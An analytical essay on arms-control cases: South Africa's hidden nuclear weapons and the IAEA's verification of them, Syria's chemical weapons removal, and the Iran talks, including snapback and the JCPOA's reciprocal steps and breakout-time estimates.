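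In 1986 the US Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. The act included a ban on nuclear trade among its measures against apartheid. That year the American ambassador for nuclear affairs told South Africa's foreign minister that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform. Iraq faced a similar mixture of demands in the 1990s. The way the sanctions on South Africa ended suggests that Pretoria had understood them correctly. President George H. W. Bush lifted the act's sanctions on July 10, 1991, the day South Africa joined the NPT, but the five conditions he had required De Klerk to meet all concerned apartheid.

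Nobody tried sanctions aimed only at the bomb for long, so we can't conclude that they would have worked. In 1981 Reagan eased American demands over both apartheid and the nuclear program. South African officials had also decided to drag out talks with the IAEA for as long as possible, which suggests that they valued the bombs for their own sake. In 1987, when the IAEA moved to suspend South Africa's membership, Botha announced that he was ready to negotiate about joining the NPT. The agency put off the decision, and South Africa went on building bombs.

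### The plan to hide the bombs

De Klerk was willing to disarm well before he was willing to admit that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. In November 1989 his officials discussed how to join the NPT without revealing the arsenal. Inspectors would certainly find traces of weapon-grade uranium at the pilot enrichment plant, and even three years of cleaning would not remove them all. So the officials proposed to admit that South Africa had made such uranium but deny that it had made weapons. De Klerk accepted the plan. One aim of the dismantling, according to an official document of February 1990, was to make that denial credible.

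Stumpf describes South Africa's silence as a delay and correctly notes that the NPT did not oblige it to report weapons it had already dismantled. He and a colleague also say that officials feared being treated like Iraq, where inspectors were confronting the government and blowing up facilities. That fear may explain why South Africa kept quiet when it joined the treaty in 1991, but it can't explain the original plan, which De Klerk approved more than a year before the inspections in Iraq began.

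The inventory presented to the first inspectors included a few hundred kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, but nobody asked what it was for. "They never asked us, so we never had to lie," Stumpf said later. That description is generous. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), the inspectors' own account, reports that the agency used information from member states to request visits to a site in the Kalahari and to abandoned buildings near the Pelindaba nuclear center. Officials readily let the inspectors in but claimed not to know exactly what had gone on there.

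In the Kalahari, the inspectors saw a corrugated metal building with a concrete floor and heard that the air force used it as a store and workshop. The description matches a shed that, according to Stumpf, South Africa had built over one of its two test shafts. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence of nuclear testing at the site, where South Africa had in fact never carried out a test. It also reported no evidence that the list of facilities was incomplete. The factory where South Africa had built most of its bombs, about 15 kilometers from Pelindaba, was not on the list. Because workers had removed all the nuclear material from it before the inspection agreement took effect, South Africa did not have to declare it, and a declaration that left out a whole weapons program could still be complete under the treaty.

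Outside pressure did help bring about the disclosure. David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reports that inspectors soon suspected a weapons program because of the uranium metal in storage. Leaks reached the press, and in late 1992 the ANC charged that the government might be hiding weapon-grade material. De Klerk acknowledged in his speech that such charges were turning into a campaign.

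### How the IAEA checked the declaration

The IAEA first checked whether South Africa's list of nuclear material was correct. From November 1991 its inspectors visited about once a month, measured the declared material and compared it with the list. Checking whether the list was complete was harder, because the pilot enrichment plant had run for fifteen years without inspection. A separate team of senior IAEA staff took on that job.

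South Africa first offered the team the pilot plant's operating records. The team did not think these were enough and also obtained accounting records, figures for electricity use since 1980, records of imported uranium and the records of a second, larger enrichment plant. The inspection agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. The team sampled them at random and looked closely at periods when production had changed. Inspectors also analyzed uranium from the plants and took environmental samples at suspect sites to look for traces of nuclear work.

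The team then compared how much uranium-235 had entered each plant with how much had come out. On paper, both plants had put out less than they had taken in.

### A worked uranium balance

An enrichment plant divides its incoming uranium, called the feed, into two streams. The small one, the product, is richer in uranium-235, and the large one, the tails, is poorer. The plant doesn't create or destroy uranium-235, so two equations must hold, apart from losses and material still inside the machinery:

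Feed = product + tails

Uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in tails

Suppose a plant receives 100 tonnes of natural uranium and makes product that is 90 percent uranium-235. The state declares all its product except 55 kilograms, enough for one bomb. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) gives the feed and tails percentages below, which are averages for South Africa's pilot plant.

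| Stream | Uranium (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 100,000.0 | 0.711% | 711.0 |
| Tails | 99,715.2 | 0.456% | 454.7 |
| Product actually made | 284.8 | 90% | 256.3 |
| Product declared | 229.8 | 90% | 206.8 |

The feed contained 711 kilograms of uranium-235, but the tails and the declared product together contain only 661.5 kilograms. The missing 49.5 kilograms is in the hidden bomb. The bomb weighs only 55 kilograms out of 100 tonnes of feed, so small weighing errors could hide it in the total weight. It is much easier to see in the uranium-235 balance, where the missing material is 7 percent of the uranium-235 in the feed.

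This works only if inspectors know what is in the tails. If the state in this example reported tails of 0.506 percent, the books would balance almost exactly and would not reveal the bomb. An honest mistake of the same size in the other direction would make an innocent state appear to be hiding material.

South Africa had measured its enriched uranium carefully but not its tails, which had little commercial value. Workers had filled the storage cylinders in layers, and the uranium-235 content varied between 0.2 and 0.6 percent. Cochran puts the uncertainty in the average at 0.071 percentage points (one standard deviation). The plant had produced about 371 tonnes of tails, so at two standard deviations, the usual margin for this sort of test, the uncertainty comes to 526 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for more than ten bombs. Cochran inferred from South African statements that the actual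 gap was between 88 and 105 kilograms, about two bombs' worth. That was well within the margin of error, but the balance alone could not rule out two hidden bombs.

The team narrowed the gap by rechecking the records, especially those of highly enriched uranium recovered after the plant closed. It also tried a method that did not depend on the tails. Thousands of operating records showed which parts of the plant had run each day and how much uranium had passed through them. The team used these to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and the result was consistent with the declared amount. Albright estimates that the plant could make roughly one bomb's worth a year at best. To hide that much, South Africa would have had to falsify the equivalent of a year's production in the records and keep them consistent with its electricity use and uranium deliveries.

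At the larger plant, which made reactor fuel, the explanation was simpler. According to Baeckmann and colleagues, the accountants had entered inaccurate standard values for the tails from one period. The operating records showed much more uranium-235 in the tails, and samples from the cylinders confirmed this.

### After the disclosure

De Klerk's speech allowed the IAEA to investigate the weapons themselves. Two members of its team were already at Pelindaba, following up the discrepancies, and visited the bomb factory the next day. Weapons experts joined them for three longer visits between April and August 1993. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the team interviewed the program's senior staff and audited every transfer of highly enriched uranium between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the bombs. It concluded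 that Armscor had returned all of it. The team also compared serial numbers on surviving parts with the factory's logbooks, and inspectors watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and concrete.

Nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first bomb's non-nuclear parts, or how much natural and depleted uranium the program had used. Robert Kelley, the team's weapons engineer, says in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that South Africa granted every request for access but had ruled out two subjects in advance, its foreign suppliers and its military delivery systems. He thinks these limits were reasonable and did not prevent a conclusion. But his first lesson from the case is that a state should not destroy evidence before anyone has analyzed it. Inspectors had to weigh this against the danger of keeping bomb designs, and in 1993 the team recommended destroying the remaining records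 after three months. The IAEA later lost its own files on the daily work in South Africa and shredded those that turned up in 2008.

By September 1993, the IAEA was satisfied that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the pilot plant could have made. It did not formally conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010, after inspectors had measured the contents of many drums of nuclear waste. Verification took this long even though South Africa cooperated, had good records, and had already destroyed its small arsenal.

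South Africa's other weapons got much less scrutiny. American personnel destroyed much of its missile capability under a separate arrangement. South Africa had developed biological weapons in the 1980s, despite ratifying the treaty banning them in 1975. It also had a chemical weapons program, which it ended before joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995. "Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons programs," an article in the *Nonproliferation Review*, reports that only the nuclear dismantlement was internationally verified. No inspectors audited what the chemical and biological programs had made or confirmed that South Africa had destroyed everything.

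## Syria, the Iran talks and the case for great-power unity

Unlike De Klerk, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had shown no wish to disarm. On August 21, 2013, his forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, near Damascus, killing more than 1,400 people by the American count. Less than four weeks later, his government joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and promised to give up its whole arsenal. On the unity view, a change in Russia's position explains the reversal.

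A government can resist outside pressure for a long time if a powerful ally arms it, trades with it and vetoes action against it in the Security Council. The argument for great-power unity is that the government will comply once that ally sides with its opponents, because nobody is left to protect it. A comment published with the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) made this argument, concluding that Assad had little choice but to cooperate once Russia was on board.

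### From the attack to the agreement

President Obama had warned in August 2012 that using chemical weapons would cross a red line, and after Ghouta he prepared air strikes. But according to The Century Foundation's *Red Line Redux*, strikes heavy enough to shake Assad could have made the United States responsible for the chaos that followed, drawn in Russia and Iran, and endangered Obama's secret nuclear talks with Iran. Britain's Parliament voted against taking part on August 29. Two days later Obama asked Congress for approval, which he looked unlikely to get.

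On September 9 the secretary of state, John Kerry, said publicly that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons, but that Assad wasn't about to do it. Thomas Countryman, then the State Department's senior nonproliferation official, recalls in the Stanley Center's *The Right People and the Right Question* that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, replied that Russia might be able to make Syria agree. A contributor to the New York Times' *Can Syria’s Chemical Arsenal Be Destroyed?* (2013) was doubtful, warning that President Putin was improvising and might not be able to force a deal on Assad.

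The two governments were better prepared than this exchange suggests. Hanna Notte, a political scientist who interviewed American and Russian officials about the deal, found that the governments had already been discussing Syria's chemical weapons. The Pentagon had set up a group in January 2013 to work out how to remove and destroy them. Officials on both sides could draw on the Cooperative Threat Reduction programs, through which the United States had helped Russia and other former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons since the 1990s.

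Kerry and Lavrov reached agreement in Geneva on September 14. Under the OPCW's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), Syria had a week to list its chemicals, munitions and sites, and had to eliminate all of its chemical weapons material and equipment by mid-2014. The United States and Russia had also agreed on an estimate of Syria's chemical weapons. This made it harder for Syria to submit an obviously incomplete list and count on Russia to defend it, though the estimate could not reveal weapons that neither country knew about.

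### What Resolution 2118 required

On September 27 the OPCW's Executive Council approved a timetable, and the Security Council made it binding that evening by a vote of 15 to 0. By then Russia had vetoed three Western-drafted resolutions on Syria, according to The Journal, an Irish news site.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2118* (2013) barred Syria from using, making, keeping or transferring chemical weapons. Syria had to give inspectors immediate access to any site, and to any person the OPCW had grounds to think important. The OPCW had to begin inspections by October 1 and visit every listed site within 30 days. It also had to inspect any other site that a member state identified, unless the director-general thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. If the director-general reported a delay, the OPCW's Executive Council had to meet within 24 hours and consider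 telling the Security Council.

The dispute was over what would happen next. Chapter VII of the UN Charter allows the Security Council to order sanctions or authorize force. In paragraph 21 of the resolution, the Council decided "to impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria did not comply or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. But the paragraph lists no measures, sets no date and gives no procedure for deciding whether a violation has happened, so the Council would have to pass another resolution to punish Syria. That takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, so Russia could block it alone.

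The two ministers gave opposite impressions of the paragraph at the UN Security Council's *7038th meeting* (2013). Kerry said the Council would impose measures if Syria failed to comply. Lavrov said that the resolution did not fall under Chapter VII, that it allowed no automatic coercion, and that any violation would have to be "100 per cent proved". Syria's obligations were binding in either case, because UN members must carry out the Council's decisions. But Lavrov was right that penalties would not be automatic, and the vague wording was needed to win Russia's vote. Notte lists Chapter VII among the few points on which the American and Russian negotiators did not agree quickly.

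### Removing and destroying the chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention normally requires a state to destroy its own chemical weapons at its own expense and forbids anyone to transfer them. Neither rule suited Syria, which was in a civil war. Syria told the OPCW that it could not pay for destruction abroad, so the OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) set up a trust fund for voluntary contributions. The Security Council had already authorized other states to take and destroy the weapons. According to Horner's *Syrian Chemicals Destroyed on U.S. Ship*, several countries were candidates to host the work, but all declined. The United States therefore installed the destruction equipment on a cargo ship, the Cape Ray.

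Syria had to collect the chemicals from sites around the country and drive them to the Mediterranean port of Latakia. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships picked them up there, and Russian and Chinese warships helped guard the convoy.

| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy equipment for making chemical agents and filling munitions | November 1, 2013 | Done on time |
| Ship out mustard agent and the main nerve agent ingredients | December 31, 2013 | Last shipment left on June 23, 2014 |
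| Ship out the other chemicals bound for destruction abroad | February 5, 2014 | Last shipment left on June 23, 2014 |
| Destroy production facilities | In stages, the last by March 15, 2014 | Twelve remained in July 2014 |
| Destroy the mustard agent and main nerve agent ingredients abroad | March 31, 2014 | Work on the Cape Ray ended in August 2014 |
| Destroy the other chemicals abroad | June 30, 2014 | Finished in January 2016 |

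Syria also missed a renegotiated deadline of April 27 for shipping everything out. It then held back the last 100 tonnes or so, about 8 percent of the stockpile, for two months. Syria and Russia blamed the fighting. American officials said Syria was dragging its feet, and the Arms Control Association's *Last Chemical Arms Materials Leave Syria* has some evidence for both explanations. The State Department pointed out that the road from the last site had been safer earlier, but Syria had not moved the chemicals then. Syria moved them within a week of an OPCW meeting at which many countries had criticized the delay, so the criticism probably hurried the move. A Russian diplomat said militants still surrounded the site and that Syria had taken a "calculated risk". If that was true, the danger had not made the move impossible.

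The Cape Ray loaded about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals at the Italian port of Gioia Tauro and sailed into international waters. About 20 tonnes was mustard agent, ready for use in weapons, and the rest was DF, an ingredient of sarin. Two machines mixed the chemicals with water and reagents and heated the mixture. This made the DF at least 99.9 percent less toxic, according to the OPCW's *U.S. Completes Destruction of Sarin Precursors from Syria on the Cape Ray* (2014). Nobody had neutralized chemical weapons at sea before. The crew ran the machines around the clock six days a week and finished on August 18, in less than the 60 days the Pentagon had announced. Finland and Germany took the liquid waste. Plants in Europe and the United States destroyed the less dangerous chemicals, and Syria destroyed 120 to 130 tonnes of isopropanol, an industrial alcohol, at home.

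The United States paid most of the cost. Russia sent more than 130 trucks and armored personnel carriers, along with tents and field kitchens. Britain pledged $3 million to the trust fund at the September meeting.

The production sites took longer because Syria wanted to convert them to other uses, which the convention allows if the other parties approve. In a July 2014 compromise, Syria agreed to demolish seven hangars and seal five underground structures, with sensors to detect tampering with the plugs. The operation dealt with 1,308 tonnes of chemicals in total, according to *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026), though Assad's government had kept some weapons.

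### What each power wanted

Obama wanted to uphold the ban on chemical weapons without another war in the Middle East. Kerry told the Security Council that air strikes could only have weakened Syria's arsenal, while the deal would eliminate it. Russia wanted to prevent an American attack that might bring down Assad. It also wanted peace talks that included his government, and recognition as Washington's equal, which Notte found mattered a good deal to Russian officials. China's foreign minister opposed any military solution and recalled that his country had suffered chemical attacks in the Second World War, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2013).

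These aims were compatible for the moment. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva explained the deal as a trade between governments with different priorities. Obama could claim to have upheld the norm, while Assad would stay in power and might keep receiving conventional arms from Russia. Bargaining theorists call this issue linkage. Two sides that cannot split one prize can still agree if there are two prizes and each side cares more about a different one.

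This account is hard to reconcile with the idea that Assad gave in because Russia had abandoned him. Russia kept supplying him with arms and diplomatic cover. In *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, reviewed by Quillen (2026) under the same title, Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf give Russia nearly the opposite role. Obama had called for Assad to go, so he could not credibly promise that a disarmed Assad would be safe. Assad had also seen NATO help overthrow Qaddafi after Libya gave up its weapons. They argue that Russia's backing made Assad confident enough to surrender his stocks. Quillen objects that they can always pick whichever of their three factors (credible threats, assurances and the target's motives) fits the case. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but the evidence that Russia reassured Assad is stronger than the evidence that it threatened to abandon him.

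The Council on Foreign Relations' *Would Syria Deal Be Coercive Diplomacy Success* warned in 2013 that outsiders could not tell why Assad had agreed to the deal. Russia might have privately threatened to cut off its support, and the Obama administration had an interest in crediting its own threat of force. Makdisi and Pison Hindawi (2017), in *The Syrian chemical weapons disarmament process in context*, interviewed people involved and found that Western governments described the process as coercion while Syria and Russia described it as consent. Notte, drawing on later interviews, gives the American threat of force more weight than any other factor. One Russian diplomat told her that the Syrian government "had a gun to its head". Russia had little reason to flatter American policy, so his remark is stronger evidence than similar claims from Washington.

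Russia wanted Assad to survive, which had helped produce the deal and later led Russia to protect him from punishment for breaking it. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who was carrying out chemical attacks. The team blamed Syrian government forces for some attacks and the Islamic State for others. In February 2017 Western members responded to the government's attacks by proposing sanctions, including a ban on supplying it with helicopters. This was the second vote that paragraph 21 had left for later. Nine members voted in favor, enough to pass the resolution, but Russia and China vetoed it.

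That April, a sarin attack killed civilians in Idlib province. Putin blamed Assad's opponents, as RAND's *How the West Can Press Putin to Keep Assad in Order* (2017) recounts, and in November Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. In June 2018, a majority of OPCW members set up a new investigation team by a vote that no state could veto. Russia rejected the team's authority. *Chemical Weapons Impasse Reflects Russia’s Broader Conflict With the West* (Notte, 2021) treats the dispute as part of a wider fight over the rules of international institutions.

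### Unity in the Iran talks

The Syrian agreement needed Russian and American cooperation for about a year, while the nuclear dispute with Iran needed it for nine. From 2006 the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany, known as the P5+1, dealt with Iran together. The Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear program between 2006 and 2010.

| Resolution | Date | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | Main effect |
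|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | July 2006 | 14–1–0 | Demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and threatened sanctions |
| 1737 | December 2006 | 15–0–0 | Banned sales of sensitive nuclear and missile goods; froze some assets |
| 1747 | March 2007 | 15–0–0 | Banned Iranian arms exports; froze more assets |
| 1803 | March 2008 | 14–0–1 | Added travel bans and cargo inspections |
| 1835 | September 2008 | 15–0–0 | Repeated the demands without new sanctions |
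| 1929 | June 2010 | 12–2–1 | Banned sales of major weapons to Iran; restricted its missile work and banks |

In both Resolution 1696 and Resolution 2118, the Council threatened measures under Chapter VII but stated that it would need a further decision to impose them. It made that decision on Iran five months after Resolution 1696. A threat that requires a second vote is therefore not empty if the states with vetoes are willing to act, and Russia had much less at stake in Iran's enrichment program than in Assad's survival.

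Russia did not want a nuclear-armed Iran close to its southern border. It also preferred to deal with the problem in the Security Council, where it could soften sanctions and keep out any authorization of force. The sanctions resolutions rested on Article 41 of the Charter, which covers only measures short of force. Russian companies were completing Iran's first nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and Resolution 1737 allowed that work to continue. China, which bought a lot of Iranian oil, usually worked to delay and weaken the sanctions, and the Council never banned Iran's oil exports. But China did not want to cast a veto alone once Russia had agreed.

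The toughest resolution, in 2010, followed American concessions to Russia and mistakes by Iran. The Obama administration had canceled a plan, opposed by Russia, to put missile defenses in Poland and the Czech Republic, and shortly before the vote it lifted sanctions on Russia's state arms exporter. In September 2009 Western leaders had revealed that Iran was building a hidden enrichment plant near Qom. Iran had then backed away from a plan to send most of its enriched uranium to Russia, which made it harder for Russia to argue for patience.

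Russia and China accepted these sanctions but objected to the heavier American and European measures of 2012 against Iran's oil exports and central bank, which the Security Council had not authorized. Much of the economic pressure on Iran before the 2015 deal therefore came from only part of the P5+1.

In March 2014 Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine, and the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions on Russia. Sergey Ryabkov, one of Russia's chief negotiators, hinted that Moscow might retaliate in the Iran talks, but it did not. President Obama told the *New York Times* in July 2015 that he was surprised by how Russia had kept the two disputes separate. The Syrian operation also continued after the annexation, although Notte reports that NATO dropped a plan for a joint mission with Russia to protect the Cape Ray.

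Russia had its own reasons to continue the talks. If they failed, the United States or Israel might bomb Iran, whereas an agreement would open the country to Russian business. In November 2014, during the talks, Russia signed a contract to build two more reactors in Iran. In April 2015, three months before the final agreement, Putin lifted the ban on selling Iran S-300 air defense missiles. In the last days of negotiation, Russia and China also backed Iran's demand for an early end to the UN arms embargo. In *US-Russian Arms Control in the Middle East*, Notte accurately describes the cooperation as never without friction.

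### How snapback got round the veto

Iran would accept limits only if the UN sanctions ended. Western governments feared that if Iran later cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. The negotiators therefore devised snapback, a procedure that could bring back the old sanctions even if a permanent member objected. The Security Council adopted it in Resolution 2231 on July 20, 2015.

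To start the procedure, a party to the deal notified the Council of what it believed was a serious breach. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the Council did not adopt the resolution within the 30 days, the sanctions in all six earlier resolutions returned.

Suppose Britain accused Iran of a breach and Russia disagreed. Even if Russia and every other member voted to keep the sanctions lifted, Britain could veto that resolution and the sanctions would return. Russia couldn't use its own veto to stop this, because blocking the resolution would also bring the sanctions back.

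| | Syria, Resolution 2118 | Iran, Resolution 2231 |
|---|---|---|
| Question put to the vote | Whether to impose a penalty | Whether to keep sanctions lifted |
| Effect of one veto | No penalty | Sanctions return |
| Effect of no decision | No penalty | Sanctions return after 30 days |

Russia and China gave up a good deal by accepting this, but limited the loss. Snapback was to expire after ten years, and contracts signed before sanctions returned had some protection. The Council would also restore only sanctions that both countries had already voted for. Syria was under no UN sanctions in 2013, so negotiators would first have had to agree on a list of penalties, and Russia refused any automatic punishment.

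Snapback was too drastic for small violations, because it restored all the UN sanctions or none, and Iran had declared that it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal. It also could not force any country to apply the restored sanctions. When Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognize the result.

### United on the goal or on one step

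The powers agreed on less than their votes suggest. On Syria, they agreed to remove the chemical weapons that Assad declared, but not on who had used such weapons, whether he should stay in power, or what to do if he cheated. On Iran, they agreed that it should not have a nuclear weapon and, for some years, that it should face moderate sanctions. They disagreed about how hard to press Iran and how long to keep weapons from it.

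Limited agreement among the powers was enough to get the chemicals out of Syria, a task with a defined end that took nine months. It was a poor basis for enforcing the permanent ban on using such weapons, because Russia would have had to help punish its ally years later. In the Iran deal, the powers dealt with this problem through snapback, which settled the penalty while they still agreed.

Pauly's work suggests that unity may also help by reassuring the target as much as by pressuring it. A state facing several opponents worries that it will satisfy one and still be punished by another. Pauly calls an outside actor who can wreck a bargain in this way a spoiler. If the great powers agree on terms, the target has fewer spoilers to fear. This fits Syria, where the deal removed the immediate threat of an American attack and left Russia's protection in place. Adding powerful states to one side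 does not guarantee success by itself. By a count Pauly cites, stronger states have got what they wanted from coercive threats only 36 percent of the time.

The other cases do not suggest that great-power unity is necessary or sufficient. Libya settled with Britain and the United States alone. South Africa built its bombs after the Soviet Union and the Western powers had all pressed it in 1977. North Korea fits the unity view even less well. Russia and China voted for every round of UN sanctions against it from 2006 to 2017, but China remained its main trading partner and its arsenal grew. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored those sanctions.

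## Iran from 2015 to 2018 and the case for reciprocal steps

Russia and China had voted for sanctions on Iran since 2006, but Iran kept adding centrifuges until 2013. Then it froze its program, and by January 2016 it had dismantled two-thirds of its centrifuges and sent almost all its enriched uranium abroad. On the reciprocal-steps view, Iran complied because the two agreements behind this change had each side take small steps on set dates. The IAEA checked Iran's steps, and each one released a step from the other side. A government can accept such terms without trusting its opponents, because it never gives up much before it gets something back.

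### The interim deal

Iran and the P5+1 agreed on the Joint Plan of Action on November 24, 2013. According to the text reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *Appendix C*, the plan would last six months and could be renewed by mutual consent. It took effect on January 20, 2014.

Iran's most worrying material was 209.1 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to nearly 20 percent. The Arms Control Association estimates that 240 to 250 kilograms, enriched further, would have been enough for one bomb. Iran agreed to dilute half of the gas and turn the rest into powder for reactor fuel. It also stopped enriching above 5 percent, installed no more centrifuges and suspended the main work on its reactor at Arak. In return, the United States and the EU suspended sanctions on petrochemicals and gold, and the United States also suspended sanctions on the car industry. Iran would also get $4.2 billion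 of its frozen money in eight installments.

The White House published the payment schedule, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *White House* (2014). Iran would receive $450 million on March 1 if the IAEA confirmed that it was halfway through the dilution, and another $450 million on April 15 if it had finished. The last payment, on July 20, depended on Iran having kept all its commitments. If the powers had stopped paying on March 2, Iran would have diluted about 52 kilograms of its uranium and received $1 billion. If Iran had stopped complying then instead, the powers would have kept the other $3.2 billion, and the main oil and banking sanctions would still have been in force.

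In November 2014, the IAEA reported that Iran was feeding uranium gas into a new type of centrifuge, the IR-5. Iran said the deal allowed this as research, while the United States called the point ambiguous. Iran stopped the test, and the two sides kept negotiating.

### From Adoption Day to Implementation Day

The negotiators finished the JCPOA on July 14, 2015. *Annex V*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the order in which each side had to act.

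| Date | Iran's step | What the other side did in return |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, October 18, 2015 | Told the IAEA that it would apply the Additional Protocol; began preparing its sites | The EU and the United States prepared the legal orders to lift sanctions, with effect from Implementation Day |
| Implementation Day, January 16, 2016 | Met the main nuclear limits, as confirmed by the IAEA | The EU ended most of its nuclear-related economic sanctions, the United States stopped applying its own to foreign companies, and the earlier UN resolutions lapsed |
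| Transition Day, due by October 2023 | Would ask parliament to ratify the Additional Protocol | The EU would lift more sanctions, and the US administration would ask Congress to repeal its sanctions laws |
| Termination Day, due in October 2025 | No new step | The Security Council would close the Iran nuclear file |

Between the first two dates, Iran shipped out 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of enriched uranium, according to the US energy secretary's statement in The Iran Primer's *Iran Meets Fordow Milestone* (2017). It also cut its installed centrifuges from more than 19,000 to 6,104, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says* reports. At Arak, workers removed the calandria, the vessel at the core of the reactor, and filled its openings with concrete.

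Implementation Day fits the theory less well than the interim deal because it was one very large exchange. Iran had to finish its part before any of the new relief arrived. It accepted the risk partly because it could undo some of what it had done. The surplus centrifuges went into a monitored hall at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, and could go back into service. The American side was even easier to reverse, because the sanctions laws had not been repealed and a later president could start applying them again.

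### The limits

*Annex I*, also published by the EEAS, gives the nuclear limits, most of which began on Implementation Day. The last column of the table comes from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, dated May 24, 2018.

| Subject | Limit | Duration | IAEA finding, May 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges at Natanz | 5,060 of the oldest model, the IR-1 | 10 years | No more than 5,060 |
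| Advanced centrifuges | Small-scale testing, with no enriched uranium kept | 10 years, with larger tests from year 8½ | Within the limits |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent, suitable for power reactors | 15 years | Not exceeded |
| Enriched uranium | 300 kg of gas, which contains 202.8 kg of uranium | 15 years | 123.9 kg of uranium |
| Heavy water | 130 tonnes, falling to 90 once the new Arak reactor was ready | 15 years | 120.3 tonnes |
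| Arak reactor | Old core disabled; new design that makes little plutonium | No end date | No work on the old design |
| Fordow, the underground plant near Qom | No enrichment or nuclear material; at most 1,044 IR-1s | 15 years | No enrichment; 1,026 installed |

Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Such reactors can make plutonium that is well suited to bombs, so the agreement limited Iran's heavy water as well as its reactor. Iran also agreed not to separate plutonium from used fuel for 15 years.

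### Why negotiators spoke of a year

American negotiators had instructions to lengthen Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Breakout time depends on the number of centrifuges, their output, and the size and enrichment level of the uranium stockpile. Negotiators could therefore allow more of one in exchange for less of another.

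Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Making enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. According to *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015) by Heinonen, who used to run the IAEA's inspections, an IR-1 centrifuge produced between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At the higher rate, the 5,060 permitted machines would produce 5,060 SWU a year, enough for one bomb in just under twelve months.

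Iran could save time by starting with its 300 kilograms of low-enriched gas. *Coming Up Short*, a post on the blog strategicsimplicity, estimates that enriching this gas took 4.7 SWU per kilogram of uranium. The gas contains 202.8 kilograms of uranium, so about 950 SWU of the work is already done, leaving 4,050. The same post estimates that a state with plenty of 3.67 percent uranium needs only about 1,000 SWU more to enrich enough for a bomb.

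| Case | IR-1s running | SWU per machine a year | SWU still needed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deals, from natural uranium | 9,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 6.7 |
| Before the deals, from the existing stock | 9,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 |
| Fewer machines, but the old stock kept | 5,060 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.4 |
| JCPOA limits | 5,060 | 1 | 4,050 | 9.6 |
| JCPOA limits, lower output | 5,060 | 0.8 | 4,050 | 12.0 |
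| JCPOA limits, higher output | 5,060 | 1.3 | 4,050 | 7.4 |

The third row shows that removing centrifuges would have achieved little if Iran had kept its uranium. Most of the effect came from shipping the stockpile out of the country.

The one-year breakout estimate, which was a reasonable approximation but not a guaranteed minimum, also depended on the output of each centrifuge. A critical analysis from the Washington Institute used 1.3 SWU, based on its reading of a remark by the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, and estimated seven or eight months. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* defends a figure of 1 SWU, arguing that Iran had little reason to hide what its centrifuges could do because it had wanted to build up a large stock quickly. The calculation also leaves out the weeks needed to rearrange the centrifuges for higher enrichment, which would lengthen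 breakout, and the possibility of reinstalling stored ones, which would shorten it.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argues that breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb, means little because that would not be much of an achievement. Iran would still have to build the weapon, and would probably want more than one. Breakout time is therefore a poor forecast of when Iran would have a bomb, but it is still a useful measure of how long other governments would have to react after inspectors warned them.

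### How the monitoring worked

At Natanz, instruments measured the enrichment level continuously and sent their readings to the inspectors automatically. Electronic seals reported whether anyone had opened them. Inspectors could enter Natanz and Fordow every day if they asked. By 2018, the IAEA had about 2,000 seals in Iran and was spending 3,000 inspector-days a year there (IAEA, 2018). About half of the surveillance images it collected worldwide came from Iran.

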